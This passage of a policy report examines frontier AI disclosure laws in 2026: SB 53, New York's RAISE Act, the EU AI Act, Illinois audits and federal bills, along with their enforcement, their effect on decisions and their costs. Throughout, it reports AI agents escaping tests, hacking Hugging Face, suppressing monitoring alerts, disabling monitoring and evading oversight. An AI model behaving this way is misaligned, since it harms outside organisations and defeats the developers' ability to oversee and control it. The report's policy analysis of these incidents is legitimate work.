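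A formal case would face a serious legal obstacle because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. Lawyers told Euronews in October that the exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope, Constantin reports. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

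The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from developing their models as well as from releasing and using them. A court could read this as applying to how a provider tests new versions of a model already on sale. But it could also read the exemption as excluding all testing of unreleased models, however dangerous. Under the second reading, the EU's strongest enforcement powers would not cover some of the incidents that most alarmed officials in 2026.

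The AI Office also needs enough staff. Its 36-person model evaluation unit would have to read the answers from every leading provider while preparing two cases against companies with far more technical experts. An open letter from several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use all available powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, the signatories pointed out that the EU's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify these claims, for example about computing use and test results.

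### California's lawsuit rests on older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI after the incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 16 November 2026 he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

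The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two older laws as its legal basis, rather than SB 53: the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances. In line with those laws, the state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, the Unfair Competition Law's figure (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

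Bonta has not had to explain the choice, but there are plausible reasons for it. State officials had already concluded that the Hugging Face incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 provides for penalties, while the older laws let a court order a company to change how it tests its models. Penalties under the older laws could also add up, because a court in a deception case may count a violation for each person misled. At $2,500 each, 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53.

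SB 53 could still help the state's case. The Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff challenge conduct that another statute makes unlawful. The complaint alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled people about its safeguards, which closely resembles what SB 53 prohibits. If the state relies on documents that OpenAI published because of SB 53, then SB 53 will also have helped create the evidence. But the state could have brought this kind of case without it, since companies made public promises about safety long before 2026.

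The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 apparently did not require the company to report these incidents. The law makes a loss of control reportable when it causes death or injury, so a company could have dozens that cause neither and owe the state no report on that ground. The attorney general learned the number of incidents through an investigation that followed a public scandal.

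The state says even the subpoenas produced limited information. According to the complaint, OpenAI provided public material, blog posts, redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders and only general descriptions of selected incidents, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI told news organisations that it had published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It added that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

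One disclosure that Bonta cites may fit SB 53 better than the Hugging Face breach did. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The deception clause in the law's definition of an incident centers on subverting a developer's monitoring, but the state would still have to prove the clause's other parts. Because incident reports are confidential, the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

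Others have also turned to general law. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI after the July breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). They could do so because the Unfair Competition Law, unlike SB 53, lets some private plaintiffs sue. The complaint's introduction relies heavily on news reports, executives' public remarks and a risk warning in Anthropic's filing to sell shares.

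An obvious weakness of relying on general law instead of disclosure rules is that somebody must first learn that something went wrong. SB 53 is supposed to help officials learn this early. In the best-documented case of its first year, they learned it from the victim and from OpenAI's announcement, then used powers that predate SB 53 to find out more.

### Independent audits

An audit could find a false disclosure without a scandal or a whistleblower. California and New York both dropped yearly audits from their bills, but Illinois kept them. Its frontier AI law, SB 315, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. It takes effect at the start of 2027, so no developer has yet been audited under it.

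In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could have checked which safeguards were in place on release day, what the autonomy tests had found, and how staff had interpreted the framework before anyone complained. An outside group had only published text to argue from. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports also show that a reader with private access can find weaknesses that are not visible in the public version.

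One state's audits could also help other states, because the same few companies publish much the same frameworks everywhere. An audit in Illinois could expose a false statement made in California or New York, if officials there can see the results.

An audit can only be as demanding as the standard it applies. If a framework promises only "regular" security tests, an auditor can confirm that the company ran some without assessing whether they were good enough. An auditor that the company chooses and pays also has a reason to be lenient, a familiar problem in financial auditing.

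There may also be too few qualified auditors. METR's study of AI research at one company, Anthropic, took about 11 weeks. A yearly audit of a whole framework would cover more subjects, perhaps in less depth, and several developers would need one at about the same time. This is a practical reason to phase audits in. California's abandoned clause would not have required them until 2030, which looks late given the incidents of 2026.

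Developers have also promised audits to the federal government. President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026, according to "What's In A Name?" by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. On 3 December, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026).

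If the companies keep that promise, the largest American developers will have auditors regardless of what state law requires. However, the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Until then, it will be unclear what the auditors should check. The commitments are also voluntary, so a company could hire an auditor for a narrow task or end the arrangement later.

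SB 53's ban on false statements could make the federal promise somewhat easier to enforce. A company could face a penalty in California if it told the public that an independent auditor had examined its safeguards when the auditor had examined only its paperwork.

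## Whether the information has changed decisions

A disclosure law is worth having only if somebody acts differently because of what companies disclose. Legislators could use the information to decide whether to tighten the rules, and regulators could use it to choose which company to investigate. Business customers could pick a safer supplier or give a model less access to their systems. Investors could avoid a company that looked likely to face lawsuits. Developers could check their own systems for a flaw that a rival had reported, and researchers could study a previously unnoticed danger.

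Companies and politicians changed their positions on frontier AI several times between July and December 2026. The laws deserve credit for these changes only if the facts behind them became public because of the laws. If a victim, a journalist or a company acting voluntarily revealed the facts, people would probably have learned them without a disclosure law.

### OpenAI asks for more of a law it had opposed

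OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but on 21 August 2026 it publicly asked California to strengthen the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potentially serious incidents. OpenAI defined such an incident as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

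That definition fits the Hugging Face breach closely. The definition does not require anyone to be hurt, so it covers the kind of event that SB 53 missed. It probably would not cover the German wiki incident, where OpenAI's agents stole nothing.

The facts behind the request came from the victim's announcement and OpenAI's voluntary confirmation, not from a disclosure required by California law. Constantin adds that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

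OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), an expert suggests that stricter rules could protect the company's lead because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. OpenAI already knew what its models had done, so the public attention probably influenced its change of position more than any new information did.

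The same article has a better example of a developer acting on a test result. OpenAI said that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached a critical safety threshold and might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. The company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security. SB 53 may have contributed to that decision, since it requires OpenAI to follow its own framework. But the framework predates the law, and after July the company had other good reasons to be careful.

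### Newsom's change of mind

Governor Newsom's change of position was more striking because he revived ideas from a bill he had vetoed. His 18 September order gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. According to Kuang, he wanted proposals on outside safety evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of the frameworks that SB 53 requires, a kill switch, and incident reporting that would include "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

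Kuang describes the order as a response to the OpenAI and Anthropic breakouts and to growing public alarm. Earlier that month, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that the technology could "kill all humans", and several industry leaders had endorsed a call by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, for a slowdown. Newsom therefore had information from a victim, from companies' voluntary statements and from a former employee. The researcher's warning was public, so it did not come through SB 53's whistleblower channels.

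In recommendations published on 18 November, the Governor of California proposed that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that independent testers check models throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would need verified plans for containing their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

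SB 53 may have contributed more to these proposals than the public can see. The agency that wrote them consulted Cal OES, which receives large developers' confidential summaries of risk from internal use of their models. Those summaries could be directly relevant to recursive self-improvement, because companies automate their research in-house. Officials may have been worried by something in the summaries.

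But the governor's office publicly gave other reasons. It cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped tests and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms, and growing concern about companies' efforts to have AI build new AI. Much of the detailed public evidence on automated research came from Anthropic's own reports and from METR's study, which Anthropic allowed voluntarily.

The same events had less effect on other politicians. Kuang reports that President Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy". Eleven days after Newsom's order, Trump signed the voluntary White House accord instead of seeking a new statute.

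### The bills in Congress

Congress had started work on frontier AI before the Hugging Face breach became public. A bipartisan group led by Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill taken from the broader Great American AI Act, so the breach probably had little influence on its content.

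That first version resembled the state laws. It included risk-management frameworks, reports on individual models and incident reporting, and it added independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its sponsors wanted national standards to avoid differing state rules.

The breach soon entered the debate. Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed in August to add language on containing models. Representative Lori Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. Three other House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December.

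All three bills go well beyond disclosure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, while MONITOR would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let officials require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

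The sponsors' stated reasons came mostly from public events. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. Her co-sponsor Don Beyer pointed to recent incidents and experts' warnings. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had given similar reasons in September, after what he called four years of learning from experts, companies and researchers.

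On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others wrote to the Senate that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what unreleased models could do or whether companies were keeping their own safety commitments. The letter cited the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers. These groups want stricter rules and have a reason to emphasise the gap. Still, they were writing more than eight months after SB 53 took effect.

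| Decision | Facts its supporters relied on | How the facts became public | Known role of a disclosure duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's request, 21 August** | Hugging Face breach | Victim, then OpenAI voluntarily | None |
| **Newsom's order, 18 September** | Breakouts at OpenAI and Anthropic; a researcher's resignation | Victim, companies' voluntary statements, press, former employee | None |
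| **California's proposals, 18 November** | Dozens of breakouts; automated AI research | Mostly the same, plus voluntary reports and METR's study | Possible, through confidential summaries sent to Cal OES |
| **Original FRONTIER Act, 23 July** | Rapid progress and catastrophic risk in general | Work on the bill began before the breach became public | None |
| **SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts, autumn** | Breakouts; warnings from experts and executives | Victim, companies, press, experts | None |

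### What the laws themselves contributed

The public evidence suggests that the duties to publish and report contributed little to the main policy changes of 2026. This conclusion is firmer for the published documents than for the confidential ones, because a politician who learned something important from a safety framework could have cited it, while an official who learned it from a private summary might have had to keep it confidential.

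SB 53 did help in another way, by giving people a text to amend. OpenAI and Newsom could both name a specific gap in it and propose to close it. Pho reports that Senator Wiener, who wrote the law, thought Newsom should have accepted the original, stricter bill. New York and Illinois also borrowed from SB 53, but legislators can copy a statute without reading the disclosures made under it. This benefit comes mostly from passing the law, so it does not justify making companies file reports every year.

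In a few cases, somebody did use the documents. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with its report on GPT-5.3-Codex and complained publicly. In Europe, the AI Office read what OpenAI and Anthropic had sent about the summer's incidents, found it inadequate and asked for more. The European case comes closest to what supporters of disclosure had in mind, although the office had first heard about the Hugging Face breach from a blog post.

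The year's events also support incident reporting in principle. Newsom rejected a kill switch in 2024, partly because he wanted better evidence. Sixty-four days after Hugging Face announced the breach, he ordered work on one. Politicians evidently respond when they learn that a model has escaped its developer's control. The state laws did not provide that kind of information because they define an incident so narrowly.

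A wider definition might also have given officials an earlier warning. Constantin writes that OpenAI's agents had been running a breakout for months before the Hugging Face hack. If OpenAI had noticed and reported it in the spring, then before the models reached another company, someone could have asked how OpenAI contained them. But OpenAI's monitoring missed the messages on the German wiki, so the company might have had little to report.

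Regular reports would also be less selective than the news. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, yet the public had heard about only some of them. Legislators who rely on the press learn mainly about incidents that harmed an outsider or made a good story. To judge whether the problem is growing, they need to know how often agents get out of control, including when nothing dramatic follows.

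Even dramatic information took time to have an effect. OpenAI made its request 36 days after Hugging Face's announcement. California's proposals came 125 days after the announcement, and the MONITOR Act came after 140. None of these had become law by early December. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

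### Someone has to sort the reports

Even when incident reports reach the right office, they can achieve nothing if nobody works out which ones matter. In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and co-authors count triage, the sorting of incident information by importance and urgency, among California's important early choices. They also argue that the state has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

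The short statement that SB 53 requires gives Cal OES staff little basis for deciding whether to alert the governor immediately or hold the report for the annual summary. If legislators widened the definition of an incident, the office would have many more reports to sort and need people who understand both AI and emergencies.

California seems to be acquiring some of that expertise. Michael Chen, one of the Carnegie writers, has since moved to Cal OES. Several of the writers have a stake in the "trust but verify" approach, which they helped develop for Newsom's working group, and one, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic. The writers describe SB 53 as a critical first step and an experiment that could inform federal policy. They argue for it mainly by describing what good implementation could achieve, and they expect incidents to become more frequent as capabilities improve.

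A case from the American car industry shows how triage can fail. After defective Firestone tyres contributed to many deaths, Congress passed a law in 2000 requiring carmakers to regularly send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration data on deaths, injuries and complaints. Some General Motors cars had an ignition switch that could slip, turning off the engine and disabling the airbags. In 2007, agency staff considered formally investigating airbags that had failed to open in these cars, but decided against it.

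General Motors did not start recalling the cars until 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. The company had withheld what it knew about the defect, so better analysis might not have been enough. But in *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts to Identify and Investigate Vehicle Safety Concerns* (2015), the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA did not screen complaints thoroughly or follow standard statistical practice when analysing carmakers' data. NHTSA missed the pattern even though it had a legal right to the data and many years of experience, both of which would help Cal OES.

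### The Toxics Release Inventory

Supporters of disclosure often cite a much more successful law, the US Toxics Release Inventory. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The law covered manufacturing plants with at least 10 full-time employees and a list of chemicals that began with about 300. If a plant made or used more than a set amount of a listed chemical, it had to report how many pounds it released each year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published the figures for each plant, but the law did not require anyone to pollute less.

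Reported releases nevertheless fell by about 45% between 1988 and 1995, according to *Reinventing Environmental Regulation from the Grassroots Up* (Fung and O'Rourke, 2000), which attributes much of the drop to public pressure on the worst polluters. Local groups and journalists could identify these polluters by ranking the plants. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the EPA first released the data.

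Managers also learned from their own numbers. In 1988, before the EPA had published anything, Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90% within about four years. A legal duty to measure can change a company's behaviour before any outsider reads the results. SB 53 could work this way if writing a risk assessment made a developer notice a danger it would have missed, but the leading companies were already writing such assessments.

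Some of the reported improvement was probably not real. The plants estimated their own releases. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared the reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported declines did not always match the readings.

Reporting thresholds also distorted the totals, because a plant that fell below the threshold stopped reporting its remaining pollution. In *What Do We Really Know?* (2008), Bennear estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. AI companies could cause the same distortion by training more of their best models below California's compute threshold.

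### When disclosure works and why it often fails

The Toxics Release Inventory is one of 18 disclosure policies that Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) compare in *Full Disclosure*. They conclude that such policies often fail, and that a policy works only if users find the information relevant and easy to understand, receive it when they are making a decision, and change their choice because of it. The company must then notice the change, care about it and be able to improve. They recommend figures that users can compare, penalties for misreporting, and support for groups that can interpret the information for others.

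A well-known example shows how hard such effects are to measure. Los Angeles County began making restaurants display hygiene grades in 1998. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) concluded that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food-related illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the case and found that the result did not hold up. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the grades began, and illness later fell just as much in nearby counties that had not changed their grading.

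Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2014) are more pessimistic about disclosure in general. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, they argue that legislators like disclosure because it looks cheap and offends few people, but that ordinary people rarely read or understand what companies give them. They add that each new notice draws attention away from the others. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two of every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement.

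This criticism applies only partly to frontier AI. It is aimed mainly at disclosure meant to help ordinary people deal with better-informed businesses. The important readers of a safety framework are officials, evaluators, journalists and engineers, who read technical documents for a living. METR, the Midas Project and Zhu have shown that a few determined readers can find weaknesses that most people would miss. But legislators may still like disclosure for the political reasons Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe, and even specialists have limited time to read frameworks as they get longer.

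Frontier AI also meets the conditions that concern the companies, because the large developers are few, well known, and able to change how they test and contain their models. OpenAI's behaviour after July suggests that public attention can make such a company change its security and its position on legislation.

The information itself is harder to compare. A resident could compare two factories by the pounds of a chemical they released, but each AI developer defines its own danger thresholds and describes its safeguards in its own words. In June, xAI dropped one of the few numerical limits in these frameworks. Without common measures, it is hard to rank developers and therefore hard to apply the pressure on the worst performers that Fung and O'Rourke considered so important.

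Customers can read a transparency report when a model comes out, in time to help them decide whether to adopt it. But incident reports are confidential, so customers, investors and engineers at rival companies cannot act on them. There is little public sign that anyone has switched suppliers or sold shares because of a document these laws required.

Because catastrophes are rare, it is also hard to tell whether an AI developer has judged the risk correctly. Readers of the Toxics Release Inventory could see each year whether a plant was improving. But if a developer judges the risk of a catastrophe to be low and none follows, the judgement may have been right or the company may have been lucky.

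Reports of near misses would give readers more events to count. A regulator could compare how often each company lost control of a model, how long it took to notice, and whether the same failure happened again. But a careful company would probably detect more of these events than a careless one, so a fair comparison would also have to account for how closely each company was watching.

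## What the laws cost

Since the disclosures changed few decisions in their first year, the case for the laws depends heavily on whether they are cheap. California has estimated what SB 53 costs the state, but there seems to be no official estimate of what any of the three measures costs companies. The European Commission published its impact assessment for the AI Act in 2021, before negotiators added the duties for general-purpose models. The company figures below are therefore proxies, mostly from a reporting rule that a federal agency once proposed.

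### What governments spend

In his 2026–27 budget, Governor Newsom requested 11 new positions to run SB 53. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), two of them, at $618,000 a year, were for Cal OES, to set up channels for incident reports and confidential risk summaries. Eight were for the state's Department of Justice, at $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that. A later agenda from the committee (2026) lists one more position at the Department of Technology, which reviews the law's definitions, and $360,000 for temporary staff and consultants.

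The three requests total about $3.2 million in the first year and $2.7 million in later years, plus the cost of the technology position. Committee staff left two of them open in March and recommended approving the third, from the Department of Technology, in April.

The sums are tiny for a state government. Cal OES's share is about 0.02% of its $3 billion budget, and the same budget includes a slightly larger request, $668,000, to help cities and counties plan for pets during evacuations. The drawback is that two new employees may have to handle every incident report and risk summary that developers send.

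Legislators saw a lower estimate when they considered the bill. In August 2025, the Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and $2 million a year, according to an Assembly analysis published by CalMatters. At that point, the department was still going to receive the incident reports. Late amendments gave that job to Cal OES, whose costs the analysis did not include, but the department still requested eight staff. The bill also created a group, at an estimated $2.5 million, to plan a public computing cluster, which has little to do with disclosure.

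New York will charge large developers pro rata shares of the cost of running its office. The statute gives neither the office's budget nor the formula for the shares, so any estimate is rough. California's requests work out at about $300,000 per position at Cal OES. If New York's office had ten staff at that cost and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $600,000 a year, probably more than it would spend on the paperwork.

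At the same rate, the EU's 36-person model evaluation unit would cost about $11 million a year. That figure is only a rough guide, since European salaries differ and the unit does much more than read disclosures.

### Staff hours and lawyers

The closest official estimate of a company's costs is for a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed under President Biden. Developers of advanced models and owners of large computing clusters would have had to report to the bureau every quarter. The bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total, for between zero and 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided the total by 15 to get 333 hours a year per company. If the total was right but only five companies had to report, each would have needed 1,000 hours.

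Rinehart also asked three language models to act as a compliance officer and estimate the first year's work. ChatGPT's answer was 280 hours, Grok's was 380 and Claude's was 1,140. He also cites a guess of $570,000 to $815,500 a year from Peko Wan, the chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company that does not train frontier models.

AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* applies a similar method to the RAISE Act, apparently to the stricter text before the amendments. The language models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year, or roughly the work of one full-time employee.

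At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in California's official assessment of its privacy rules, Claude's 1,140 hours would cost about $115,000. That would be at most about 0.02% of a large developer's revenue, because SB 53's heavier duties begin at $500 million in annual revenue. The last row of the table uses $395 an hour, the highest market rate Rinehart cites, which is for software engineers on contract.

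| Proxy for one company's yearly cost | Hours | Cost | Share of $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposed federal rule, official estimate** | 333 | $34,000 | 0.007% |
| **Proposed federal rule, Claude's estimate** | 1,140 | $115,000 | 0.02% |
| **RAISE Act, highest estimate, lawyers' wage** | 2,810 | $283,000 | 0.06% |
| **Proposed federal rule, Wan's highest guess** | Not given | $815,500 | 0.16% |
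| **RAISE Act, highest estimate, $395 an hour** | 2,810 | $1.1 million | 0.22% |

None of these figures is reliable. Three industry groups told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. Rinehart also describes a 2018 review of 200 federal paperwork estimates by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The review found that one estimate was too low by as much as $270 million and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

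But the estimates would have to be far too low for the laws to be a significant expense for the biggest companies. If the highest figure in the table were ten times too low, the true cost would be $11 million. That would be a burden for a company at the threshold, at 2.2% of revenue, but it would be less than 0.06% for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

### Evaluations and audits

The hourly figures leave out most of the cost of testing models. A serious test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon takes specialists, computing time, and sometimes laboratory work. SB 53 doesn't require any particular test, but a large developer has to carry out the tests it promises in its framework.

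How much of this is due to the law depends on what the developer would have done without it. SB 53's sponsors argued that its requirements were minimal compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily, according to a Senate analysis published by CalMatters. They gave no figures, but the claim is plausible for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had safety frameworks before the law. The law costs more for developers that would otherwise have tested less, but it is also most likely to change what those developers do.

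Audits could cost more than all the paperwork. Illinois will require one every year from 2027, but auditing a whole safety framework has no established price. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic does not help estimate one, because METR does not charge for such work. A hypothetical $2 million audit would exceed every estimate in the table and equal 0.4% of revenue for a company at the threshold. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), from a technology industry group, argues that mandatory audits would add inflexible costs without making AI safer.

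Illinois also places duties on the auditors, who could face penalties for breaking them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warns that this could deter the independent researchers who now evaluate models. With fewer people willing to do audits, audits would probably cost more.

### Delays, secrets and lawsuits

A delayed release could cost a developer much more than the paperwork. For a new model expected to add $1 billion a year in sales, each week of delay would cost about $19 million. But none of the three measures requires a company to wait for official approval, so any delay would come from finishing the documents, and developers were already publishing long system cards with their models.

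New York's original bill was riskier for developers because it would have banned releasing unreasonably risky models. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, an essay for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that a blocked release threatens small developers more than compliance costs do. Governor Hochul also objected to the bill, writing in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments removed the ban, so most of the a16z argument about blocked releases no longer applies.

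The best-known limits on access to a model in 2026 were not caused by these laws. In April, Anthropic chose to offer its Mythos model only to vetted organisations. On 12 June, the federal government used export controls to block access to Mythos and Fable for people who were not US citizens, according to CSIS.

Perault and Ramaswamy also worry that work on catastrophic risk would take staff away from more common safety problems. This is a real burden for a small team, but both state laws now exempt developers below the revenue threshold from publishing risk assessments.

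Publication could also expose trade secrets. Both state laws let developers redact them, but CCIA objects to having to justify the redactions, which does take lawyers' time, and would prefer a full exemption for confidential information.

California removed a more serious risk before it passed SB 53. The July 2025 version would have made large developers publish their assessments of risk from internal use, which might have shown competitors what their unreleased models could do. Under the final law, developers only have to send summaries of these assessments to officials. A summary could still leak, but it would probably do far less damage than stolen model weights or training methods.

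The direct legal risk is modest. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million in the July version to $1 million, and the RAISE Act expressly rules out private lawsuits under it. However, plaintiffs can use developers' published frameworks as evidence in lawsuits under other laws, which gives developers one more reason to promise less in them.

### Whether the laws keep out competitors

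Compliance costs can protect established companies from new ones, because a large company spreads the same fixed cost over more revenue. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law, which found that profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones.

Richardson and Tanenblatt (2026) report in *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* that PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up, budgeted $10,000 for compliance but spent more than $344,000 on each deployment before going out of business. They also cite Harvard Kennedy School researchers who calculated that a 200% increase in fixed compliance costs would turn a start-up's 13% operating margin into a 7% loss.

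Neither example fits the frontier laws well. PerceptIn closed before SB 53 took effect. In the Harvard calculation, tripling compliance costs lowers the margin by 20 percentage points. If revenue stays the same, compliance costs must have started at about 10% of revenue. For a company at SB 53's revenue threshold, the highest proxy for compliance costs is 0.22% of revenue, and tripling that would lower the margin by less than half a percentage point.

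The state laws place few duties on smaller frontier developers, and a company that can pay for a training run above 10^26 operations can easily afford them. CSIS notes that the California and New York laws place duties only on model developers, so a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model has none.

The charge is more persuasive in the EU, which has no revenue test. CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26, based on public estimates from May 2026. Kaplan's disclosure showed how unreliable such estimates can be, but the European threshold clearly covers many more models. A small company that trained one of them would owe the same heavier duties as Google or OpenAI.

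Opposition from large technology companies suggests that the laws don't mainly protect them. Anthropic supported SB 53, but OpenAI lobbied against it before asking for a stronger version in August 2026. TechNet and CCIA, which represent large technology companies, also opposed the bill. The RAISE Act passed despite millions of dollars in lobbying by big technology firms, according to its sponsor's press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025). Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reported that the act's supporters included start-ups and investors.

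CCIA complained that the two states' bills focused on large developers and overlooked dangerous models from small ones. This is almost the opposite of a16z's complaint, and it describes the amended laws more accurately.

The charge could become more serious if legislators added yearly audits or approval before release. Both have high fixed costs, which would give established companies a better reason to welcome regulation.

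### Costs for companies in other states

Perault and Ramaswamy's main objection is constitutional. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states, and courts have inferred a rule, called the dormant Commerce Clause, that a state may not burden that commerce too heavily even when Congress has passed no law. Under a test from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*, a state law is invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that developers in cities like Seattle and Austin would pay for New York's rules, while New Yorkers would gain little safety.

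Such claims are hard to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement. The Court pointed out that farmers could change all their operations, change only the part that supplied California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that AI developers don't have these choices. A safety policy covers the whole company, nobody can reliably keep a freely downloadable model out of one state, and a company that offers its chatbot for free has no price to raise.

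The essay is probably right that AI developers have fewer ways to avoid a state's rules, but the costs are much smaller than in the pork case, where the dissenting justices cited $290 million to $348 million. Ten large developers spending $1.1 million each would spend $11 million in total. Readers in every other state can also read a framework published to satisfy California, so some of the benefit crosses state lines too. The essay appeared before SB 53 became law and criticises the original RAISE Act and a separate California bill on automated decisions.

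A free speech challenge might be more dangerous for the laws. Perault and Ramaswamy note that the federal appeals court covering California has found that similar disclosure rules for social media companies violated the First Amendment. If judges applied the same reasoning to safety frameworks, California could pay to defend its law and still lose part of it.

### Duplication

A company covered by several of these laws can reuse much of its compliance work. CSIS compared nine frameworks: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the commitments companies made in Seoul and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine called for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess risks and take steps to reduce them. California and New York require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster, so a developer can publish one set of documents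 for both.

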